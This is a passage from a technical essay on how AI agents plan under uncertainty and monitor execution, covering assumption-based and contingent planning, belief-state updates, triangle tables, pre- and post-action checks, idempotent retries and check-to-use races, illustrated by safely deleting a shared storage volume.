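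A planner with this much freedom could assume that the goal is already true. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues' planner, A0, therefore does not, by default, assume facts that appear in the goal. It can also attach a penalty to each assumption. For the reset, a designer could set the penalty to p·L, the average loss from never checking, which was 48 minutes with the earlier figures for v7. The planner would then choose to list the mounts, which takes a minute, or to leave v7 alone.

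In a test problem that involved collecting coins from different floors of a building, A0 returned a plan of length 8 with five assumptions. When each assumption was weighted ten times as heavily as an ordinary action, A0 returned a plan of length 31 with no assumptions, and the search took about five seconds instead of a tenth of a second. A0 also avoided unnecessary assumptions. In a delivery problem, a simpler method that fixed every unknown fact before planning made 92 assumptions, while A0 made two.

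Writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anybody will notice when it fails. In *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains*, Albore and Bertoli (2004) call a plan safe if it succeeds whenever the assumption holds, and if a monitor can detect from the agent's observations any failure of the assumption that endangers the plan.

Whether a monitor can detect that P mounts v7 depends on the actions in the plan. The original reset produces the same four success codes whether or not P mounts v7, so no monitor could tell the difference. Adding list_mounts(v7) makes the difference observable. If the plan leaves v7 in place, P's mount doesn't endanger anything, so the agent doesn't need to detect it or replan because of it. In Albore and Bertoli's experiments, safe plans kept replanning to a minimum and were still efficient to generate.

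For a deletion, the designer should also require the monitor to detect a false assumption before the agent deletes anything. If the agent deleted v7 and then tested whether P still works, the test would reveal that the assumption was false, but no new plan could bring the data back.

### Plans that work in every possible situation

Contingent and conformant planners don't guess which situation they are in. They keep a belief state b, here the set of all situations the agent may be in, and update it with two operations:

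- apply(a, b) = { result(a, s) : s ∈ b }, allowed only if the precondition of a holds in every s ∈ b;
- observe(o, b) = { s ∈ b : o is a possible observation in s }.

If an action has several possible results, apply includes all of them.

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Starting from the initial belief state, every action must be allowed, and the goal must hold in every situation still possible at the end. A contingent plan may branch on observations, and the goal must hold in every situation still possible at the end of each branch. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) studies contingent plans that must succeed whatever the initial situation was and however the actions turn out.

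For the reset, the initial belief state contains two situations: one in which only S mounts v7, and one in which both S and P do. After detach(v7, S), nothing mounts v7 in the first situation, and P still mounts it in the second. The precondition of delete(v7) is false in the second situation, so the planner can't use that action, even if the chance that P mounts v7 is tiny. It finds the three-step plan that leaves v7 alone.

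With that plan, the company keeps paying for a volume that perhaps nobody needs. If the goal also requires the agent to delete v7 when no other service uses it, there is no conformant plan in this model, because no fixed sequence of actions deletes the volume in one situation and keeps it in the other. The contingent plan in the first table still works, because the agent lists the mounts before deciding whether to delete v7.

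Contingent planning can also fail to find a plan. If the goal requires v7 to be gone in every case, no branch can remove it without harming P when P mounts it. An assumption-based planner would still return a plan for the case where P doesn't mount v7. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues built one set of test problems in which crates had to go into depots that might all be unavailable. None of these problems had a conformant plan, but A0 solved most of the ones they report.

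### How quickly the possibilities multiply

With 10 unknown yes-or-no facts, the agent may be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. A belief state is a set of situations, so there are up to 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 belief states, a number with 309 digits. No planner could examine them all, but it may need to examine only a few.

A plan often needs much less detail than the full belief state contains. If each of ten services might mount v7, there are 1,024 combinations, but a contingent plan needs only two branches, one for when no service other than S mounts the volume and one for all other cases. A designer can keep such plans small by letting the agent observe directly whether any service other than S mounts v7. Checking each service separately could lead to many more branches.

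Even so, planning gets harder in the worst case as the planner assumes less. The results below are for deciding whether a plan of any length exists when a finite list of true-or-false facts describes each situation.

| Kind of planning | What the planner knows | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | The exact initial situation and the exact effect of every action | PSPACE-complete |
| Conformant | A set of possible initial situations; no observations | EXPSPACE-complete |
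| Contingent with partial observation | A set of possible situations; observations reveal only part of the current one | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Problems in PSPACE need memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the description, and those in EXPSPACE may need memory that grows exponentially. 2-EXPTIME limits time, which may grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the description. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues credit the classical result to Bylander in 1994 and the conformant one to Haslum and Jonsson in 1999. Rintanen published the contingent result in 2004.

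Making assumptions can remove much of this difficulty. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues prove that their problem is EXPSPACE-complete if the planner may assume none of the facts the initial description leaves open, and PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, if it may assume all of them.

These are worst cases over everything a designer could write down, and they don't mean that resetting a volume is hard. An agent can also avoid building the whole contingent plan in advance. *Interleaving Execution and Planning for Nondeterministic, Partially Observable Domains* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, 2004) presents an algorithm that alternates between planning and acting. The algorithm always stops, either because the agent has reached the goal or because the system has detected that progress is no longer guaranteed. It solved problems that an established planner could not solve by planning everything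 in advance. For the reset, the agent could plan as far as list_mounts(v7), run that part, and then plan the rest, as long as it takes no irreversible step while the plan is unfinished.

### What is still taken for granted

A conformant or contingent plan works in every situation the planner considers, but those situations may not include the real one. Suppose a service R that isn't in the model also mounts v7. After a reliable "no" for P, the only situation left is one in which no other service uses v7, so the agent deletes the volume. Only local closed-world information about the mounts of v7 would rule out services like R.

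The planner also relies on the description of what each observation means. Suppose the mount list covers only the staging account. A correct description would allow P to be missing from the list whether or not it mounts v7, so observe would remove neither situation when P is missing. But if the designer wrote that a missing entry proves there is no mount, observe would remove the situation in which P mounts v7, even if that is the real one.

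The conformant plan needs no observations and doesn't depend on who mounts v7, but it still depends on the action descriptions. If S can't run without a volume, even briefly, detaching v7 could cause an outage. All these plans also rely on the persistence assumption unless the designer models changes that other people might make.

An agent that uses probabilities can treat an unreliable observation as weak evidence. It can then lower the probability of a situation instead of removing it from the list of possible situations. Somebody has to supply the probability of each observation in each situation.

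### A belief state for a language model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) maintains such probabilities in a separate program and gives them to a language model. Kumar and colleagues' agents could choose when to query a belief, but here the model receives only a fixed description of the task and the current belief. It never receives the transcript of earlier actions and observations, so the probabilities are its only information about past events. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that two transcripts can support exactly the same belief and still lead a model to act differently because their wording differs.

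After each action a and observation o, the program updates the probability b(s) of each situation s in two steps:

1. Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)
2. Correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / η

T gives the probability that the action leads from s to s′, Z gives the probability of the observation in s′, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the agent found no other service on the mount list, and this correction lowered the chance that one was using v7 from 2% to about 0.21%. If the agent then waits an hour, during which there is a 1% chance that another service mounts the volume, the prediction step raises the chance to 0.21% + 99.79% × 1%, or about 1.2%.

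An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake. An agent using that version here would still believe the figure was 0.21%, however long it waited. Without the prediction step, the agent in effect applies the persistence assumption to everything, including facts that its own actions change.

One of the two test tasks is Tiger, a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. In the textbook version, the agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door would still lose 6.5 points on average. A second sound from the same side makes it 97% sure, and opening the other door then gains about 6.7 points on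 average. The task therefore penalises an agent that acts on a single piece of evidence. The second task is a simulated cyberattack in which the agent works through a graph of possible attack steps.

According to the abstract, the engine improved task scores, the accuracy of the agent's probabilities, and the consistency of its decisions. The abstract lists six baselines. Four use a language model: one simply reacts, two reason in text first, and one describes its beliefs in words. The other two, QMDP and POMCP, are classical planning methods. But according to the methods section, Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only three of these baselines, with 40 paired runs instead of the planned 300 × 3, and only three of ten planned tests of individual design choices, with 25 paired runs each. The full study would have needed about 100,000 model calls, which they couldn't afford.

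The abstract also reports that a replication with an open-weights model confirmed the effect, but the methods section states that no such replication was run. Until the full study is done, the paper is better evidence that the design can be built than that it works well. The improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, because the engine is given a model of the test environment in advance, including its probabilities. Kumar and colleagues similarly built their beliefs from knowledge of each game.

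Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that a correct belief contains everything an agent needs to choose the best action, but a language model with that belief may still choose a different one. The prompt they describe requires the model to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward. In Tiger, this rule leads the agent to listen until it is fairly sure, but it would work badly for v7. Suppose deleting the volume is worth 60 minutes, and there is a 2% chance of losing 2,400. The expected immediate reward is 12 minutes for deleting and minus 1 for listing the mounts, so under this rule the model should delete at once. By the earlier figures, listing the mounts first would save 43 minutes on average and take 1.5. The rule misses this saving because it doesn't account for what the agent could do with the information.

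The format of the belief matters too. With 1,024 situations, the engine's update takes about a million multiplications, which is quick, but the full list makes a long prompt. One of the formats therefore shows only the most likely situations and combines the rest into a single entry. When there are many situations, an unlikely one such as "P mounts v7" could be merged into that entry, even though it matters most for the deletion. A designer should keep a situation on the list if acting in it would do serious harm, however improbable it is.

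The engine can sometimes detect that its list of situations is wrong. If the model allows only S and P to mount v7 and the storage system reports R, that observation has zero probability in every listed situation. The engine then records the event for an operator to review and continues with an arbitrary belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe this as a diagnostic, not a safeguard. An agent that is about to delete a volume should stop then, because none of its listed situations can be the real one.

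## Checking before and after each step

A plan that works in every situation on the planner's list can still fail in one that isn't on it. The agent therefore needs execution monitoring, which means comparing the world with the plan while the plan runs. Just before delete(v7), it could make three kinds of check:

- Action monitoring tests the preconditions of the next action. Here the agent looks up whether v7 exists and whether any service mounts it.
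- Plan monitoring tests everything the rest of the plan still needs. The agent also looks up whether somebody has taken the name v8, which create(v8) will need one step later.
- An effect check tests whether the last action worked, here whether S has really stopped mounting v7.

### The triangle table

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe PLANEX, the program that carried out the robot Shakey's plans. At each step, PLANEX had to determine whether the actions so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan still had to run, and whether the robot could run that part from its current situation. A list of actions alone doesn't provide enough information to determine this, so they stored each plan in a triangular table that records where each fact comes from and which actions depend on it.

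In the table for the reset, each row is a point in the plan. The first column of facts lists the initial facts that the next action needs. Each later column lists the facts that one action made true and no later action has undone. Bold type marks the facts that the next action needs or, in the last row, that the goal needs. The 1972 tables contain only facts from add lists, but this one also includes "S does not mount v7" as a fact that detach(v7, S) makes true.

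| Point in the plan | Initial situation | detach(v7, S) | delete(v7) | create(v8) | attach(v8, S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before detach(v7, S) | **S mounts v7** | | | | |
| 2. Before delete(v7) | **v7 exists**; **no service except S mounts v7** | **S does not mount v7** | | | |
| 3. Before create(v8) | **v8 does not exist** | S does not mount v7 | v7 does not exist | | |
| 4. Before attach(v8, S) | | S does not mount v7 | v7 does not exist | **v8 exists**; v8 is clean | |
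| 5. At the end | | S does not mount v7 | v7 does not exist | v8 exists; **v8 is clean** | **S mounts v8** |

The facts the plan needs from action i onwards are the bold ones in the first i columns of row i and every row below it. Fikes and colleagues call this rectangle a kernel. The kernel for delete(v7), the second action, contains four bold facts: v7 exists, no service except S mounts v7, S doesn't mount v7, and v8 doesn't exist. The bold facts further to the right don't count, because the remaining actions will make them true.

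Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field, points out that a kernel is exactly what regression produces. Let Cᵢ be the conditions that the plan needs just before action aᵢ, and let the last set, Cₙ₊₁, be the goal. Then

Cᵢ = precondition(aᵢ) ∪ (Cᵢ₊₁ − facts that aᵢ makes true)

provided that aᵢ doesn't make anything in Cᵢ₊₁ false. For example, create(v8) makes it true that v8 exists and is clean, so the only condition before it is that v8 does not exist. The table compares the results for the reset with what each action needs by itself, and adds a stricter goal that also requires v7 to be gone.

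| Next action | What this action needs | What the rest of the plan needs | Added if v7 must be gone at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| detach(v7, S) | S mounts v7 | S mounts v7; v7 exists; no service except S mounts v7; v8 does not exist | (nothing) |
| delete(v7) | v7 exists; no service mounts v7 | v7 exists; no service mounts v7; v8 does not exist | (nothing) |
| create(v8) | v8 does not exist | v8 does not exist | v7 does not exist |
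| attach(v8, S) | v8 exists | v8 exists; v8 is clean | v7 does not exist |
| (none: goal reached) | (nothing) | S mounts v8; v8 is clean | v7 does not exist |

PLANEX tests the rows from the bottom up until it finds one whose conditions all hold. If that is the goal row, it stops. Otherwise it runs the action in that row and starts again from the bottom. If it finds no such row, it calls the planner for a new plan.

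With the original goal, this procedure would never delete v7. The last two rows fail at the start because v8 doesn't exist, but the row for create(v8) requires only that v8 not exist. PLANEX would therefore skip the first two actions, create v8 and attach it. Fikes and colleagues noticed that their program sometimes corrected the planner's blunders in this way, because it skipped steps that did nothing for the goal.

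Now suppose the company wants to stop paying for v7, so the stricter goal applies and the agent has to delete v7. If detach(v7, S) fails without an error, S still mounts v7. The row for delete(v7) then doesn't hold, but the row for detach(v7, S) still does, so PLANEX detaches again. Testing the rows therefore also checks the effects of actions, but only the effects that the plan needs.

The same procedure can also get stuck in an endless loop. If create(v8) reports success but creates nothing, its row still holds, so PLANEX will keep running it. Fritz traces such loops to errors in the model, such as a description that lists an effect the action doesn't have. A limit on the number of attempts ends the loop, and an agent that reaches the limit should suspect that the action's description is wrong.

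### A fault that action monitoring finds too late

Suppose another team already has a volume called v8, with data on it. An agent that monitors only the next action checks that S mounts v7, then detaches v7. It checks that v7 exists and that nothing mounts it, then deletes it. The agent doesn't discover that the name v8 is taken until just before create(v8), when v7 has already been deleted and S has no volume.

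Plan monitoring finds the fault before the first action. The first three rows require that v8 not exist, the fourth requires it to be clean, and the fifth requires S to mount it. No row holds, so the agent stops while S is still running on v7. A taken name is a small problem, because the agent can choose another. But if the agent lacked permission to create volumes, and somebody had listed that permission as a precondition of create(v8), discovering this only when it reached that step would leave S down until somebody granted the permission.

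PLANEX might not need a new plan when the name is taken, because Fikes and colleagues replaced specific names in plans with variables where they could. In one of their examples, a robot crossing a second room to reach a third finds the connecting door locked. PLANEX may be able to reuse the first part of the plan to take the robot through a fourth room instead. Similarly, the reset could continue with v9. Creating a different volume is harmless, but a designer would have to prevent the reset from deleting a different one.

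Plan monitoring needs more lookups to provide its extra protection. With the stricter goal, it tests 15 facts over the whole reset, including the final goal test, while action monitoring tests 5. False alarms therefore also build up faster with plan monitoring.

Some alarms are also premature. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2000) treats the timing of a check as part of the decision. According to Fritz, one of Boutilier's reasons was that a condition that is false now may be true again when the plan needs it. A driver who hears about a traffic jam on a road she won't reach for hours needn't turn back. The other team might likewise remove its v8 within minutes. But the agent should still wait before deleting, because the deletion comes before the step that needs the name, and the agent can't undo it if the name stays taken.

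An agent built on a language model often can't do plan monitoring because it chooses one tool call at a time and so has no remaining steps to work back through. To make monitoring possible, a designer has to make the agent write out its steps before it starts, and a person or program has to list each step's preconditions and effects.

### Choosing what to observe

PLANEX tested kernels against the robot's stored model of the world, so the tests were only as reliable as the observations behind that model. Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi (1986), in *Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans*, built a program that selects facts worth verifying, inserts a request into the plan to observe each one, and works out the expected sensor reading. A different reading during execution reveals a discrepancy. For the reset, such a program could produce the safe assumption-based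 plan, with list_mounts(v7) before the deletion and an empty list as the expected result.

According to Fritz, Doyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for choosing which facts to verify: how uncertain the fact is, whether later actions depend on it, how important it is, and how easily the agent could recover if it proved false. The mounts of v7 meet all four criteria. Nothing later in the plan depends on whether detach(v7, S) changed the label that a web page shows for S, so that fact fails the second criterion. Regression determines mechanically whether later actions depend on a fact, while the other three criteria need estimates like those for p and L in the rule for deciding whether to check.

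Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, turned the idea behind PLANEX into a general algorithm that works for any planning language in which regression is possible. They prove that, if the action descriptions are correct, the algorithm runs an action only if the plan from that action onwards is still valid, and always picks the latest such action. Software can work out these validity conditions before execution starts, so the agent only has to test them as it goes. Fritz contrasts this with systems that simulate the rest of the plan after each surprise, which use less memory because they don't store conditions, but take longer when the agent has to decide.

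A plan can also remain valid while another becomes better. Fritz and McIlraith encountered this problem in robot football, where robots observe the field about ten times a second and can't replan each time something differs from the prediction. Fritz and McIlraith therefore also regress the comparison between the chosen plan and its alternatives. Suppose an agent can either copy v7's data elsewhere and delete the volume, or leave v7 in place, which the company considers equivalent to spending 30 minutes of work. Copying takes a minute per 10 GB, and v7 holds 100 GB, so the agent plans to copy and delete. Regression reduces the comparison to one condition, that v7 holds less than 300 GB. If v7 has grown to 120 GB, copying and deleting is still the better choice, even though the prediction was wrong. At 400 GB the plan would still work, but copying would take 40 minutes, so leaving v7 in place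 would be better.

Testing such conditions was on average about a hundred times faster than replanning in simulated failures on standard planning problems. The test is conservative, so it can trigger replanning even when the old plan is still the best one, because confirming that would require more planning.

Preconditions and goals don't always include the reason for a choice. In an example that Fritz adapts, a woman wants to fell a tree and carry it home, and her doctor has told her to rest whenever she is very tired. The planner expects her to tire after three chops, so it schedules a rest after the third. If she is exhausted after two, she can still carry out every remaining action, but the third chop breaks the doctor's rule and she faints. Fritz and his co-authors solved this by attaching to each step the condition the planner had assumed when choosing it, and dropping the plan if that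 condition fails. An agent that chose to delete v7 because its label read "disposable" should record that reason too, since every precondition of delete(v7) still holds if somebody changes the label.

### Checks before an action

Like *StateMirror*, *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests conditions that software can find in the action itself. The first experiment used 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid human-written commands, and the other 7,944 were altered versions with a nonexistent program, broken syntax or an option that the program doesn't have. The checker tests whether the command parses, the program exists, and each option appears in the program's help text.

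The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught every command with broken syntax or a missing program. The option check caught 91.6% of the invalid options and caused all 198 false alarms. Each false alarm involved a real option that the checker had failed to extract from the help text and therefore, under the closed-world assumption, treated as invalid.

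When the checker abstained on options with one dash and several letters, such as `-xf`, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. But none of the invented errors had that form, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether abstaining misses errors. False alarms also matter more in practice than in this test, where four fifths of the commands were invalid. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, the checker would catch about 48 of the 50 invalid commands in every thousand and flag about 67 valid ones, so more than half its alarms would be false. Althoubi sensibly recommends blocking a command only for broken syntax or a missing program, and just warning about doubtful options.

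The second experiment covered 640 edits to 224 Python files. Before applying each edit, Althoubi specified what the correct file would look like, so that an edit in the wrong place would be obvious even if it raised no error. Some of the files changed slightly after the edit was written but before it was applied, for example because somebody had inserted a line or changed the indentation.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | In the wrong place, with no error |
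|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff that includes surrounding lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When files had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of them. Edits that named a function went wrong in 12.7% of cases even when the file hadn't changed, because some files contained two functions with the same name. Edits that located text by exact quotation often failed too, but always with an error, so the agent can reread the file and retry.

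When an edit quotes the text it replaces, the editing software can check that the text is still there. "Replace `timeout = 30` with `timeout = 60`" works only if `timeout = 30` is in the file, and the software tests this when it searches for the text. "Replace line 40" works as intended only if line 40 still contains what the agent read there, but the software can't test this because the edit doesn't include that text. Quoted text must also appear only once in the file. When the software used the first of several matches instead of refusing the edit, it made 2.0% of exact-quotation edits in the wrong place without warning.

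Althoubi's own method accepts a unique match, or a close one that clearly beats the runner-up, and refuses everything else. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but only 51% of single edits succeeded after the file had changed, compared with 98% for plain closest-match editing. This trade-off will often be worthwhile, because a refusal takes one more step and a corrupted file may go unnoticed.

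The identifier v7 is like a line number in that it selects a volume without describing what should be there. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume contained an identifier but didn't specify the volume's environment. A request to delete "v7, a staging volume that no service mounts" would let the storage system compare that description with its records.

Neither checker can judge whether an action is wise, so a well-formed command to delete v7 passes all three tests. The errors in both experiments were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the catch rates for real mistakes are unknown.

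### Checks after an action

An error message can be as misleading as a success code. For instance, when create(v8) times out, the volume may exist anyway, and retrying without checking may create a second one.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks whether a call worked before retrying it. After an ambiguous reply, the software waits briefly, then reads the external system's state to see whether the intended effect is present. If it is, the software reports success. If the effect is definitely absent, it repeats the call. If the result is unclear, it waits and checks again. The check has to cover the whole effect, because an action may have only partly worked. For example, a check that only tests whether volume v8 exists would pass even if v8 isn't clean.

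The researchers tested this in a simulator with a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial results and conflicts at three levels, with a 5%, 20% or 35% chance of a timeout. The researchers ran each combination of task, level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent produced the same effect more than once.

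| Fault level | Customer task, plain retry | Customer task, look first | Invoice task, plain retry | Invoice task, look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The paper describes the reduction as significant in every setting, but by its own figures only four of the six differences are significant at the usual 5% level. All six are in the same direction, so the effect is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the prompt for the plain version told the agent to retry without looking, and an agent without that instruction might have looked anyway.

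Success on the customer task at the high level rose from 64% to 100%. A fifth of those successful runs contained duplicates, which the success measure evidently didn't count as failures and a test of the final state alone would have missed.

In a separate comparison, agents that checked the system's state but never retried did at least as well as agents that checked and then retried. Those that never retried completed about 80% of tasks and created duplicates in 20% of runs, while those that retried completed 72% and created duplicates in 28%. One small comparison isn't enough to show that retrying is harmful, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. Checking can also mislead an agent, because many systems take a moment to show a change. An agent that reads an out-of-date copy will conclude that create(v8) failed and repeat it.

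The safest retry is one that does no harm even if the first attempt worked. An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once:

result(a, result(a, s)) = result(a, s)

Setting the size of v8 to 500 GB is idempotent, unlike adding 100 GB to it. In the model, attach(v8, S) is also idempotent. Deleting v7 twice is harmless if the storage system never reuses identifiers. If it does reuse them and somebody has since created a new volume called v7, the retry will delete the new volume.

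For other actions, the agent can send an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at one operation. A system that supports these keys won't repeat an action when it receives the same key again. The researchers compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time interval. An agent should compute the key once and reuse it for retries, since recalculating it in the next interval would produce a new key and the system could repeat the action. Two deliberate requests for identical volumes within one interval would also share a key, so the system would create only one volume.

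### Where monitoring falls short

A monitor checks only the conditions someone has written into the goal or the action descriptions, so an agent that tested every row for the reset could still delete the only backups. Adding a condition to the goal helps more than adding checks one at a time. If the goal requires a copy of v7's data to exist outside v7, and no action in the plan makes one, regression carries that condition back into every row, including the one before the deletion.

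A designer can also monitor conditions that aren't tied to any action. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) uses temporal logic, which can express requirements over time, to specify how a system and its environment should behave. A monitor checking that every production service always responds would detect the trouble at P even if nobody had thought about shared volumes, but only after the deletion.

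Effect checks have the same weakness, and the one for delete(v7) would pass, because v7 would be gone as intended. Testing P immediately after the deletion helps only if the storage system keeps deleted volumes for a while. Otherwise the agent has to find the problem before deleting v7. It can do more of its checking before the deletion by moving that step to the end of the plan: create v8, detach v7, attach v8, test that S works, and only then delete v7. Any fault in v8 then shows up while v7 still exists.

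Sensors add errors too. Wilkins (1984) explains in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* that SIPE, an early planner with a monitor, avoided part of this problem by assuming that new information arrived as logical statements, so it never had to interpret a camera image. A storage system returns structured data, which is easier to interpret, but a carelessly written program can still record an empty list from the staging account as "no service mounts v7". Even a correct reading can go out of date before the agent acts on it.

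Boutilier's method accounts for sensor errors and the resources that observation uses together. At each step, it decides which preconditions to check, then whether to continue or switch to the best alternative plan. It requires the probability that each precondition fails, the loss from attempting an action when its precondition is false, the value of the best alternative at each point, and a description of how reliable the observations are. An exact solution is impractical for all but very short plans, but Fritz reports that Boutilier's approximations handle plans of hundreds of steps with little loss of quality. Few designers will have all four inputs for a storage system. They can most easily improve the alternative plan, since an agent that could leave v7 in place loses very little by stopping when a reading is doubtful.

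## Keeping a check true until the action takes effect

Suppose the agent lists the mounts of v7 across all accounts at 10:00:00 and finds none. The model takes ten seconds to read the list and write its next command. P mounts v7 at 10:00:04, and the storage system carries out delete(v7) at 10:00:10. P loses its data even though the list was complete and correct when the agent fetched it.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a condition and acting on it. During this gap, the agent relies on the persistence assumption, which is that the condition stays true. Security researchers call the resulting fault "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In the classic case, a program checks a file and then opens it by name, and someone can put a different file under that name between the two steps.

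### Why slow models widen the gap

An ordinary program can check a record and change it within about a millisecond. An agent has to run a language model between the check and the change. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. If a person has to approve the change, the gap may last for hours.

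If there is a 1% chance in any hour that another service mounts v7, the chance of it happening in a ten-second gap is about 1 in 36,000. After about four minutes, the chance passes 1 in 1,400, which makes a one-minute check of the mounts worthwhile, so the agent should check again if approval takes longer than that. This estimate assumes that mounts happen at random, but the agent's own actions can trigger them. For example, a recovery program that detects that S has lost its volume might start a replacement that mounts v7 again.

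Other agents cause changes too. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run services together. A faulty release had left several services running the wrong software image. Agent A had to find and repair them, and agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them for the next release. A listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and B read the service's image before A repaired it. A then repaired the three services on its list, B's copy kept the faulty image, and both agents reported success. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have given the right result. Giving each agent its own objects to change wouldn't have helped, because they already changed different ones.

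### Shortening the gap

The simplest remedy is to read the mounts again just before deleting v7. If the model does this with a separate tool call, a full model step still separates the reading from the deletion, because the model has to interpret the new list before it issues the deletion. The software should therefore do the second reading and the deletion in one call.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested combined calls of this kind with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They labelled 56 of the tasks as cases where one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. With GPT-4o, combining the calls cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. Two other measures were less effective. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic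 monitor detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans.

With all three measures, the share of executed runs that contained the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a difference of about three tasks, which is weak evidence. The evidence for the shorter gap is stronger, but P could still mount v7 in the remaining 0.08 seconds.

Browser agents face the same problem when a page changes while the model is still processing it. All ten open-source agents that Jiang and colleagues tested sometimes acted on out-of-date pages. The researchers tried two remedies on one of these agents. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. Software that checked for changes immediately before each action prevented the fault in every case tested, but left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. Browsers have no general way to check a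 page and act on it in a single step, so an agent can't eliminate this gap. The researchers suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, and reject the action if the condition no longer holds.

### Closing the gap

To close the gap completely, the system that deletes volume v7 must ensure that the condition still holds at the moment of deletion. It can lock v7 so that nobody else can change it between the check and the deletion. Or it can use a guard, a test that it runs with the deletion as one indivisible step. An any-change guard blocks the deletion if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. A version guard blocks it if v7's record has a new version number, and a condition guard blocks it only if the needed condition is false.

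The table shows what each method does about three possible changes, if the storage system keeps the number of mounts in v7's own record.

| Method | P mounts v7 | Somebody edits v7's label | Somebody changes another volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read again, then delete | Stops, unless P mounts v7 after the second reading | Deletes v7 | Deletes v7 |
| Lock v7, check, delete | P has to wait, then finds v7 gone | The edit has to wait | Deletes v7 |
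| Any-change guard | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Version guard | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes v7 |
| Condition guard | Refuses | Deletes v7 | Deletes v7 |

Locks cause trouble if an agent holds them while it thinks. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. When each agent kept everything it used locked until it had finished, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents running one after another. A second method used no locks but made an agent start again if anything it had read had changed. This method was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

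CoAgent, the researchers' own system, tells an agent what has changed and lets the model decide which of its steps to repair. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and its results were correct nearly as often. But it relies on being able to undo writes, so it wouldn't suit delete(v7).

A lock on v7 needn't last that long. Once the model has decided to delete v7, software can lock the volume, check its mounts, delete it and release the lock within milliseconds.

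### A conditional write for v7

A condition guard turns the deletion into a conditional write, a change that the system applies only if a stated condition holds at that instant. If the storage system keeps its records in an SQL database, it could mark v7 as deleted with this command:

```
UPDATE volumes SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'v7' AND deleted = false AND mounts = 0
```

The database tests the second line and makes the change in a single step. If P has already mounted v7, `mounts` is 1, no record matches, and v7 stays. SQL doesn't treat this as an error, so the software has to check how many records the command changed and report an error to the agent if there were none. Otherwise the agent may carry on as if v7 were gone.

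Mounting needs a condition of its own:

```
UPDATE volumes SET mounts = mounts + 1
WHERE id = 'v7' AND deleted = false
```

If the deletion comes first, P gets an error instead of a mount on a deleted volume. To use a version guard, the designer would replace `mounts = 0` in the deletion with `version = 17`, where 17 is the version the agent saw. An edit that quotes the text it replaces works in much the same way, as long as the editing software finds and replaces the text in one step.

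### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, used a benchmark called ShiftGuard to compare these methods. It covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unreferenced file, and granting somebody a role. The researchers paired changes that make an operation unsafe with similar changes that leave it safe. For example, one operation promotes a data snapshot that has passed validation. If the validation is revised to "failed" between the check and the promotion, the record's version goes from 17 to 18 and the snapshot should no longer be promoted. An audit update also moves the version to 18, but the snapshot is still safe to promote.

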